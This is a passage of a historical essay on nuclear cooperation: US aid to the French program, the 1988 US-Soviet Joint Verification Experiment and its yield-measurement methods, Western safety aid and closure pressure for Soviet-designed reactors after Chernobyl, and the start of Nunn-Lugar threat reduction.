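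The French request list of 1973 had already combined the two aims in a single item. It asked for help making triggers smaller and lighter, both to harden them and to reach "autosafety", which probably meant a trigger that could not produce a nuclear explosion by accident. American help with this item would have made the weapon both safer and more powerful. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's staff, saw that agreeing to discuss subjects like warhead design and yield meant "clearly crossing a line" drawn in all previous cooperation.

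The French case partly supports the fear that safety talks can lead to help with capability. The missile program had its own authorization from the start and would probably have grown even if nobody had discussed safety. The safety talks stayed fairly narrow for several years, and when the French pushed for a trigger, the legal limit held, at least on paper. The larger expansion came from missile questions that had no natural limit.

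### Ullman, his critics and the French accounts

Ullman argued in 1989 that the cooperation had "almost certainly" violated American law. The White House and the State Department replied that it was entirely consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. They also objected to the word "covert", because both governments had known about the cooperation and it involved no intelligence activities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* pointed out that Ullman had avoided discussing Kennedy's 1961 request to Congress to allow exchanges with France. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design.

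Newspapers disagreed about what the government had admitted. Stars and Stripes' *Nuke dealings go way back, DOD confirms* (1989) reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged supplying information about weapon design since 1972. But the Pentagon statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times mentioned only missile systems and their command and control, which fits the declassified documents better.

Tertrais thinks the Americans may have violated the spirit of the law and at times the letter. He adds that a 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement, which allowed exchanges on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities, brought the cooperation into line with American law. If that is right, some of it had not complied before. Ullman's charge is most plausible for negative guidance on warheads, and it depends on conversations that may never have taken place. Giscard mentioned negative guidance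 in his 1991 memoirs, so it was probably used, but he could have been thinking of missiles or submarines, since he had asked Ford for negative guidance on both in August 1975.

Sources also disagree about how much France gained. Foster told the French in 1973 that the exchanges had saved them some time and money, and Galley called the help extremely useful, though he was asking for more of it. Tertrais maintains that the Americans never provided a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed alone. Even if he is right, the help could still have saved France a lot of time. *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of French nuclear weapons up to 1974, argues that the first French forces lacked technical credibility despite outside help, and that several French officials knew it.

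Britain may have helped the French nuclear program before the United States did. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French hydrogen bomb, recounts that a tip from a foreign source hastened the bomb's first successful test in 1968. A French journalist later told him the information had come from Britain. Billaud would not help the journalist with the story because of his former oath of secrecy, although the events were almost thirty years old.

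## The 1988 joint nuclear tests in Nevada and Semipalatinsk

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet and American scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions from a few meters away, under rules meant to keep them from learning anything about the bomb designs. French officials, by contrast, had offered to show the Americans their designs. The Soviet and American governments wanted to settle how to check compliance with a treaty, not to make each other's weapons safer, but the experiment was the first project on which their weapons laboratories worked together. Its planners had to let a rival learn the explosive power of a secret device while hiding everything else about it.

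### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The highest probably won because it interfered least with American weapons development.

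Neither country ratified the treaty at the time, though both said they were observing it from 1976. The original protocol required them to exchange yields and geological data from past tests once they had ratified, which would have let each side calibrate its instruments for the other's test sites. Some American senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Without ratification, the Soviet Union did not share the data that would have improved those measurements.

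### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the size of these waves at many distant stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude. They convert the magnitude into a yield with an equation of the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

where the logarithm is to base 10 and the constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. They usually rely on P waves, the compressional waves that arrive first, because distant stations can detect P waves from even small explosions.

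The constants depend on the rock. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

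Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives constants for the part of Semipalatinsk where the Soviet Union held its largest tests under the treaty:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log(yield)

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a test exactly at the legal limit would have a magnitude of 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or 6.20. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use this formula:

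log(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

With Nevada's constants, a magnitude of 6.20 corresponds to a yield of about 630 kilotons. An analyst who applied those constants to Semipalatinsk would conclude that a legal Soviet test had a yield more than four times the limit.

The remedy is to subtract a correction, called the bias, from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. Evernden and Marsh put the bias at about 0.45, which lowers the estimate in the example to 173 kilotons. That is still slightly too high, and they suspected small errors in the curves or differences in the rock. The US government accepted no correction until 1977 and then chose 0.2, which would put the same test at 355 kilotons. Its scientific advisers had picked a low value to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This created a high risk of false accusations, since every tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated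 yield by about a third.

Between 1981 and 1990, the U.S. executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, people who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, while Lynn Sykes and his colleague Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. The higher claims are about what analysts would get if they corrected too little or not at all.

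Officials also misdescribed the random error. They said seismology was accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon official told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and was equally likely to be measured above 600. A government planning to cheat could not count on random errors in its favor. A wrong bias correction, however, would distort every measurement in the same direction, and the Americans could not check the bias without Soviet data.

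### How CORRTEX works

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions at the test site itself. Its preferred method was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, describes the procedure:

1. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb. For a test near 150 kilotons it has to be slightly deeper than the bomb, at roughly 650 meters, and no more than about 10 meters away from it. They lower an electrical cable into this hole.
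2. A recorder at the surface sends pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 millionths of a second. Each pulse reflects from the end of the intact cable, and its travel time gives the cable's length.
3. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable. The crushing starts at the point nearest the bomb and moves upward, so the cable gets shorter and shorter.
4. Analysts convert the length into the radius of the shock wave. If the hole is d meters to the side of the bomb and the wave has crushed h meters of cable above the bomb's level, the radius is √(d² + h²).
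5. They find the yield that best fits the growth of the radius over time.

For the last step, American analysts used a formula from Los Alamos, in which W is the yield in kilotons, t the time in milliseconds and R the radius in meters:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

According to the formula, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion is 21 meters from the bomb after two milliseconds. A distance of 22 meters at that moment would imply a yield of 195 kilotons, so an error of one meter in the position of the cable can add about 45 kilotons to the estimate. The method is this sensitive because doubling the yield pushes the shock wave only 13 percent farther out at a given moment.

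CORRTEX and seismology both infer the yield from the motion of rock, although American officials called CORRTEX a direct measurement. The Los Alamos formula is a fit to past American explosions, mostly in Nevada, and Lamb warns that it can fail in other kinds of rock. A long container around the bomb can also distort the shock wave. The State Department expected CORRTEX to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site for explosions above 50 kilotons, though some scientists thought the error could be larger.

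CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because its cable has to be placed in a drilled hole before the explosion. It is therefore useless for verifying a complete ban, under which any test would be secret.

### Preparing the experiment

Soviet officials preferred seismology and had long resisted letting foreigners measure their tests on site. In 1987 they agreed to reconsider if the Americans could show that on-site measurement would not expose weapon secrets. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides decided to try the methods together on one explosion in each country. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

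By then Soviet technicians were working in Nevada. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that 45 Soviet personnel were living in Mercury, a government outpost in the desert, and commuting 35 miles to where the device lay 2,020 feet underground. American military transports flew equipment to Semipalatinsk, where the Soviets let the Americans drill with their own rig. Troy Wade, who ran the Energy Department's defense programs, said he had spent forty years developing weapons to protect his country, principally from the Soviet Union, and now "here they are".

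In June 1988 each government gave the other the yields, geology and seismic data for five of its past tests. The Americans also brought home rock cores from the Soviet site. Wade said the United States had never seen Soviet yields before.

The agreement on the experiment was 105 pages long, and much of it covered what each side could not see or take. In Nevada an orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Another fence protected the cables that linked Soviet instruments to the device, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. Both sides could search personal belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors at Semipalatinsk found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates packed by an American official and two contractors. US officials blamed a misunderstanding, but none of the three went back for the test.

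The most sensitive problem, which fences could not solve, was the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off. A cable a few meters away picks up the pulse, and a detailed recording of it would reveal information about the weapon's design and performance. CORRTEX needs only the pulse's arrival time, which marks when the explosion began, and American engineers designed the equipment not to record the rest. Lamb pointed out that the United States could insist on the same restriction for Soviet instruments in Nevada and require metal enclosures around the recorders to block stray signals.

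The choice of device also helped, because the Nevada explosion's only purpose was to try out the measurements, which presumably left less for a visitor to discover than an ordinary weapons test would have. The United States gave away little by demonstrating its technique, since Soviet engineers already had two cable methods of their own for tracking a shock wave.

### What the instruments recorded

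The Nevada test, named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, sat across from the Soviet scientists in the control room. He told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that his laboratory had picked a device with a yield very close to 150 kilotons. He feared that the yield would reach 200 kilotons, and feared even more that the device would fail to detonate in front of Soviet witnesses.

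CORRTEX worked, but with an embarrassing result. It put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to the Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the American method had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty.

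The State Department was probably right. If CORRTEX is accurate to a factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons could come from a true yield as low as 125. Any method will sometimes give a figure above the limit when the true yield is just below it, but the American government had refused to accept this argument for Soviet tests.

The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The New York Times later reported that the American on-site measurement gave a yield of 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes reports that he and Göran Ekström found both figures consistent with the magnitude formula he and his colleagues already used for the site, although surface waves alone allowed a yield as high as 145 kilotons. One explosion can't establish a method's accuracy, but the seismologists had based their formula on explosions elsewhere, corrected for differences in the rock, and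 had not tuned it to the on-site result.

The official yields stayed classified, along with those of the five past tests that each side had disclosed to the other. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that his delegation had proposed publishing data from the exchange and that the Americans had refused. The chief American negotiator said that the talks had never produced an agreement on release. When private groups sued for the information, the Energy Department resisted, and a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet government already knew its own yields, so the practical effect of keeping them secret was to prevent American seismologists outside the government from testing their methods against those figures.

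### From the experiment to ratification

On the day of the second test, the White House claimed that the two explosions had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators returned to Geneva to write new verification rules. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

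Bush and Gorbachev signed the new protocol in June 1990. It gave each country the right to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site and to use seismic stations on the other's territory, so each side got the method it preferred. On 25 September, the US Senate unanimously consented to ratification of the treaty and a companion agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions.

The treaty's verification system gained a legal basis sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, but soon there were almost no tests left to verify. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so American inspectors never used their new rights to measure a Soviet explosion.

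### Was CORRTEX needed?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismology had been good enough all along and that the administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Administration witnesses called the study "flawed" but produced no technical evidence when a committee asked for it.

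Later data supported the study. In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for many older tests at Semipalatinsk. Ringdal (1989), in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, compared four of them with recordings from a seismic array in Norway. Magnitudes measured from Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, matched the published yields closely, with less than half the scatter of P-wave magnitudes. Ringdal acknowledged that four explosions are a small sample. Sykes then combined P and Lg waves and found that every Soviet test at the site from 1976 to mid-1988 was consistent with the treaty, though he could not rule out violations of 10 percent or less.

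Some of the evidence about motive comes from Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control. He wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded "the inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues, because the more time negotiators spent on a method that could not police a complete ban, the easier it would be to hold off demands for one. The administration also turned down a congressional proposal to put twelve American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, then complained that seismologists lacked data from there. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, had already shown that Moscow would allow such stations by installing three around Semipalatinsk under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*,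 the group planned to set off up to 15 tons of TNT near the American site for a joint seismic experiment.

Christopher Paine worked for that group, which wanted a test ban and was among those who sued for the yields, and Gregory van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists. Their interests don't make them wrong, but the administration had a reasonable reply. The favorable verdict on seismology depended on a calibrated test site, and in the mid-1980s the United States lacked the data to calibrate the Soviet one. Lamb puts the error of the best seismic methods at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration and 1.3 with it. The joint experiment gave the Americans data from the only Soviet explosion whose yield outside experts had measured on site. C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, also argued that on-site measurement gave a cheater little chance to hide the true yield.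 Critics could answer that the United States would have received calibration data years earlier if it had ratified the treaty.

The administration openly opposed a complete ban. On the day of the Nevada test, it said that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). Thirteen days later, the United States exploded another weapon at the same site, with two Soviet scientists still there. The critics are probably right that some officials valued CORRTEX as a distraction. It is less clear that the distraction changed much, since Reagan had already declined to join a Soviet testing moratorium in 1985 and was unlikely to agree to a ban because of better seismology.

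Soviet motives were mixed too. A foreign ministry official told Paine that his government accepted CORRTEX because it did not want "to offend" Washington while it sought larger agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists, like their American counterparts, saw a way to relieve the pressure to stop testing.

### What the participants remembered

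Participants tended to talk more about meeting each other than about yields. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, said he was certain that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, which he ranked above any verification procedure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records his remark and one by Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories. Avrorin recalled an American at Semipalatinsk telling him that, having come to know Soviet people, he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war.

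These men went on working with their former rivals in the 1990s, so they had reason to see the experiment as the start of further cooperation. But it did give them months of shared work on a practical problem, which the diplomats' meetings could not have done, and by the night of the Nevada test one of them was already thinking about what should follow. Over dinner at a steakhouse, Hecker told a Soviet scientist that everything had gone well. The scientist seemed unimpressed and said that they ought to do joint science next.

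## Western help for Soviet-designed reactors after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, two years before the joint tests in Nevada and Semipalatinsk. The explosion contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and some fallout reached Scandinavia and the United States. Western governments therefore had the same reason to worry about Soviet reactors as about Soviet warheads. But the governments that paid for reactor safety wanted the owners of the worst reactors to shut them down, whereas the Americans who talked about weapon locks never expected the Soviet Union to give up its missiles.

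### What was wrong with the reactors

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more of the water boils, the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the voids are steam bubbles).

In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's advisers, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The design documents had said that the RBMK's void coefficient was negative, meaning that reactivity would fall as cooling water turned to steam. The advisers reported that losing all the water could instead raise reactivity by four to five times β, the small fraction of neutrons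 that emerge with a delay after each fission. Operators can control a reactor only because the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. Once a disturbance adds more than β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a second.

The control rods took 18 seconds to enter the 7-meter core, too slow to stop such a surge. Inserting them for an emergency shutdown could also increase power at first. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was all the way out, 1.25 meters of water sat beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected the rods, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it.

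Western experts also worried about the VVER-440 Model 230, an early pressurized-water reactor. It lacked the RBMK's instability but had little to limit the damage if something else went wrong. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, both types had poor fire protection, unreliable instruments and inadequate emergency cooling. Neither had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. In Russia, Ukraine, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, the auditors counted 25 reactors of these two types that were too expensive to bring up to Western standards.

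### What the Soviet Union fixed itself

By 1992 Soviet officials had told the IAEA's advisers about these changes to the RBMKs:

- up to 90 fixed neutron absorbers in each core, with fuel enriched to 2.4 percent uranium-235 to make up for them, which weakened the void effect;
- an operating reactivity margin of 43 to 48 rods (the margin measures how much control-rod absorption remains in the core, and according to World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the Chernobyl operators had worked to a lower limit of 15);
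- new control rods that left no column of water at the bottom and went in fully in 12 seconds;
- 24 additional fast-acting rods, which could reduce reactivity by more than 2β in less than 2.5 seconds;
- a minimum of 700 megawatts of heat for steady operation, because the reactor was hardest to control at low power;
- a two-key system to stop operators from bypassing the emergency protection while the reactor was running.

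These measures depended on each other. Designers chose 2β for the fast rods to offset a complete loss of cooling water, but this was enough only once the absorbers and new fuel had cut the void effect to less than half its old maximum. The advisers also warned that plants could lose part of the benefit if they left the richer fuel in the core longer.

Soviet engineers did most of the RBMK safety upgrades without Western money. Vasilevskii, Mikhailov and colleagues (2006), reviewing twenty years of these upgrades, date the largest share of the work to 1986–1990, before the main Western program existed. The flaw in the control rods had also been found without foreign help, at the Ignalina plant three years before the accident, but the Soviet system failed to pass such warnings on and act on them. Western aid was better suited to that problem, because it mostly paid for training, procedures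 and regulators.

### The channels of aid

Plant operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 to help each other run their plants safely. It sent experts to the Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria, which had four Model 230s. In 1991 the European Community, later the European Union (EU), set aside nearly $14 million for the same reactors. The money paid for training, cleaning, electrical repairs and spare parts. Visiting experts thought the plant became safer, but an IAEA official told GAO that the Bulgarians' commitment to safety had declined as the Western presence shrank.

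The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, announced a wider program in Munich in July 1992. It aimed to improve how reactors were operated, make quick technical improvements, strengthen regulators and, in the longer term, replace the worst reactors. But it set no dates for closing reactors and did not make aid depend on closure. Most of the money went through programs run by individual donors. The EU, the largest donor, used its PHARE program for central and eastern Europe and its TACIS program for the former Soviet republics. In 1993 the G7 also set up a joint fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). This fund, the Nuclear Safety Account, could attach conditions to its grants.

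The US Department of Energy had spent $324 million by September 1999. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) reports that the department's program had trained more than 6,000 plant operators, installed seven control-room simulators, and equipped eight reactors with displays that gathered safety readings on one screen. Staff at the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine said that simulator training had helped them handle a real incident without shutting down the plant, which saved $600,000 in electricity sales. Simpler needs went unmet, such as the roughly 2,000 more metal fire doors that Ukrainian plants needed to replace wooden ones. A local manufacturer had stopped making the metal doors because the plants could not pay.

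Donors had contributed about $1.9 billion by late 1999, including $753 million from the EU and $545 million from the United States. Experts from 32 countries and international organizations, meeting in Vienna that year, agreed that safety had improved, though nobody could measure by how much because the plants had kept few comparable records. Russia received $734 million, or about $31 million for each of its 24 main reactors, but made the least progress. Hungary and the Czech Republic made the most progress with only $10–13 million per reactor. They had newer reactors and healthier economies, so the comparison is not entirely fair to Russia.

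Secrecy caused less trouble than it had with weapons, since training courses and fire doors reveal nothing about a bomb. Liability was the bigger legal problem, because Western companies feared that victims of an accident would sue anyone who had worked on the reactor. Russia and Ukraine promised in 1993 to cover such claims, but American contractors doubted that they could enforce the promise in court. Brookhaven National Laboratory managed the American program from day to day, and in April 1994 the organization that ran the laboratory refused to do risk-reduction work without better protection.

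### Who benefited from the money?

Officials from Russia, Ukraine and central Europe complained to GAO that the EU's programs were slow and produced too many studies. Some thought the programs served Western contractors more than nuclear safety. The head of the IAEA's nuclear safety division agreed that the plants needed equipment, because earlier studies had documented their defects. EU officials replied that they had to assess the reactors before they could set priorities and that they were moving toward delivering equipment. One added that some recipients, particularly Russia, preferred money with "no strings attached".

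The EU's auditors later supported much of the complaint. The Court of Auditors found in 1998 that the European Commission had awarded about a third of its technical assistance, worth 192 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro), without competitive tendering. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked*, the court's president said Western consultants had been able to make "excessive profits" and that nobody could tell whether safety had improved. Financial Times' *Brussels savaged by auditors* (1998) reported that the Commission had spent less than half of the 850 million ecus earmarked for 1990–1997. CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety* reports that the Commission accepted some of the criticism, disputed other points and stressed how complicated the work was.

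That reply is reasonable about the delays but does not explain the missing tenders. The Commission also did not fully solve the problem of measuring results. In March 2026 the same court criticized weak monitoring of about €600 million in nuclear safety grants made since 2014, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors regrets lack of EU strategy and follow-up*.

### Upgrade or close?

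Safety upgrades make it easier to justify keeping a reactor open. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and five years left to run, for a total risk of about 0.5 percent. An upgrade that halves the yearly risk cuts the total to about 0.25 percent. But if the owner then runs the reactor for ten years instead of five, the total returns to about 0.5 percent, and running it even longer makes an accident more likely than it would have been without the upgrade. This is moral hazard again, and safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA told GAO that it was happening.

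In May 1999, Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernize its nuclear plants, including those the donors wanted closed. Lithuanian officials cited low calculated accident frequencies as proof that an RBMK reactor at Ignalina had become safer, but several American experts considered this misleading.

The Department of Energy tried to pay only for improvements that would not extend a reactor's life. In June 1999 it refused to replace a main steam isolation valve, which can seal off a steam line in an emergency, at a Russian Model 230 plant. The refusal made sense if it brought closure nearer, but if the plant was going to run anyway, it would do so with the old valve. The rule was also hard to apply consistently. The department had earlier allocated about $8.5 million to teach Western maintenance methods to RBMK staff, and good maintenance also prolongs a reactor's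 life.

The critics' argument holds only if owners would have closed their reactors sooner without aid, and there is little sign that they would have. By 1994, when donors had completed only 7 percent of their projects by value, Russian officials were already calling the closure of their RBMKs "pure fantasy". Ukraine's parliament had voted to close Chernobyl by the end of 1993, but the government kept it open because the country needed electricity. In 1995, Armenia restarted a Model 230 that it had shut down after an earthquake.

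A 1993 study by the World Bank and others estimated that replacing all the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion, more than ten times what donors contributed to safety over the decade. An EBRD official admitted that the bank's grants were too small to decide whether a country closed a reactor. By the same reasoning, they were probably too small to be the main reason a country kept one open. On balance, the aid to Russia probably reduced the risk of an accident, though it gave Russian officials a convenient argument.

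### What got reactors closed

| Plant | High-risk reactors | Main inducement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 4 Model 230s | $28 million grant, then EU membership | Missed the 1998 deadline; closed by 2003 (two) and in 2006 (two) |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 RBMKs | $38 million grant, then EU membership | Relicensed the first reactor instead of closing it in 1998; closed in 2004 and 2009 |
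| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 Model 230s | EU membership | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | 1 RBMK | About $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants | Closed in December 2000 |
| Russian plants | 11 RBMKs, 4 Model 230s | Safety aid with no closing dates | First of these RBMKs closed in 2018, after 45 years |
| Metsamor, Armenia | 1 Model 230 | Safety aid | Kept running after its restart |

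The Nuclear Safety Account's grants to Bulgaria and Lithuania required them to close reactors, but both agreements allowed exceptions. Bulgaria had to close its reactors only if it had enough replacement energy. Lithuania could keep its first reactor running if its safety authority issued a new license, and the authority issued one. Russia never accepted closing dates, though The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan* reported that the country was to get 76 million ecus (about $100 million) for plants near St. Petersburg, on the Kola peninsula and at Novovoronezh.

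RFE/RL (2000) reported in October that, apart from Chernobyl, no reactor of the most dangerous types had closed in eastern Europe. By the end of 2009, all eight in the countries joining the EU had shut down. Membership was worth far more to these governments than a $28 million grant, and the EU could withhold it until they agreed to closing dates. The EU and other donors also helped with the cost. From 2001, special funds at the EBRD supported all three countries, and Nuclear Engineering International's *EBRD looks at a new agenda in Ukraine* describes how the bank helped them replace lost capacity, rebuild grids and dismantle the old plants. It is hard to say whether membership would have been enough without this money, especially for Lithuania, which got 83 percent of its electricity from Ignalina in 1997.

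Ukraine closed Chernobyl without an offer of EU membership. In 1995 it promised the G7 that it would close the plant by 2000, but a few months before the deadline its first deputy energy minister was threatening to advise against closure unless the G7 paid for replacement reactors. The plant's director also opposed closure, because thousands of people would lose their jobs. But only one of the plant's four reactors was still working, which made it easier to close, and its notoriety made it the donors' top priority.

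The same dispute arose again over Ukraine's newer reactors. The environmental network Bankwatch complained in *EBRD money and nuclear safety in Ukraine* (2015) that an EBRD loan for safety upgrades was helping old units run past their design lifetimes. The bank denied this.

### The arch over reactor 4

Seven months after the accident, Soviet workers finished a concrete and metal shelter, the sarcophagus, over the destroyed reactor. They built it partly on the ruins, and it developed holes and cracks. In 1997 the G7, the European Commission and Ukraine set up a fund at the EBRD to make the site safe. By April 2011 the fund had received €864 million from 30 donors. It paid for the New Safe Confinement, a huge steel arch that engineers assembled nearby and slid over the sarcophagus in 2016. They designed the arch to last 100 years and to keep radioactive material in while crews dismantle the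 ruins underneath.

On 14 February 2025, a Russian drone carrying high explosives hit the arch. EBRD's *Making Chornobyl safe* describes a 15-square-meter hole through the inner and outer cladding and damage to about 200 square meters of panels. Radiation stayed within acceptable limits. According to h.ua's *Відновлення конфайнменту ЧАЕС* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, the strike and the fire that followed also damaged the lifting equipment, ventilation and power supply. In December 2025 the IAEA found that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, although its supports and monitoring systems were intact.

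The EBRD expects repairs to cost at least €500 million. It plans to start the main work in 2028 and wants to finish by 2030, before moisture corrodes the steel. In April 2026, Ukraine and the bank agreed on €30 million for the first phase. At a conference in Paris on 9 November, 14 countries and international organizations, including the United States, pledged €303 million (EBRD, 2026). That leaves a gap of roughly €200 million, and the bank does not expect Russia to contribute.

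The site could be attacked again in the meantime. In June 2026 a drone seriously damaged a building at a used nuclear fuel store elsewhere in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026).

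## Paying to secure and dismantle the former Soviet arsenal

The United States spent far more on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons than on Soviet-designed reactors. By 2005 Congress had authorized more than $5 billion for the weapons program, called cooperative threat reduction (CTR). The two governments also disagreed less about the goal. Russian officials wanted to keep their old reactors running, but START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, already required Russia to get rid of many old missiles.

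### The danger and the law

The Soviet Union broke up within months of the failed coup of August 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001) recounts that members of Congress feared that leaders of the new republics or rogue commanders might take control of weapons, that thieves might sell them, and that scientists might sell what they knew.

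The Soviet Union had never set up a comprehensive system to account for its nuclear material, which made theft harder to notice. It had relied on fences and remote locations to stop outsiders and on the Communist Party to control insiders. By the early 1990s the party had lost power and the state often paid its guards late or not at all. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, by two American weapons scientists, describes a Russian specialist asking in 1993 what to do when people no longer obeyed the rules.

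Finished warheads were probably in less danger than loose uranium and plutonium. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, visited Russian storage sites in 1997 and 1998 and said he had no major concerns about their security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). But he saw only a few sites, and some Russian officials had talked of missing warheads.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attached their proposal to a bill about conventional forces in Europe, which Congress passed in November 1991. The proposal let the Defense Department use $400 million of its existing budget to help destroy Soviet weapons, move and store them safely, and stop them from spreading. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes Nunn's warning that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction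 or the greatest proliferation of nuclear weapons in its history. That same month, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team at the Nevada test, came to Washington and asked for help with warhead safety, security and storage.

As a condition of aid, the law required the president to certify each year that a recipient was "committed to", among other things, spending its own money on dismantlement, avoiding excessive military modernization, letting Americans verify the destruction they paid for, and respecting human rights. The phrase gave the White House wide discretion, because a promise from a Russian leader could count as commitment. Belarus lost its certification for 1998 over human rights, but Russia kept its certification through the first war in Chechnya.

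### From request to scrap metal

The program started slowly. The first Bush administration had little enthusiasm for it and spent less than $30 million in the first year. Each recipient also had to sign an "umbrella agreement", which gave American staff legal immunities and set customs rules for the aid. Russia signed in June 1992, but Ukraine and Kazakhstan did not sign until late 1993. By the end of 1994 the Defense Department had lost its authority to spend $329 million of the first $1.2 billion.

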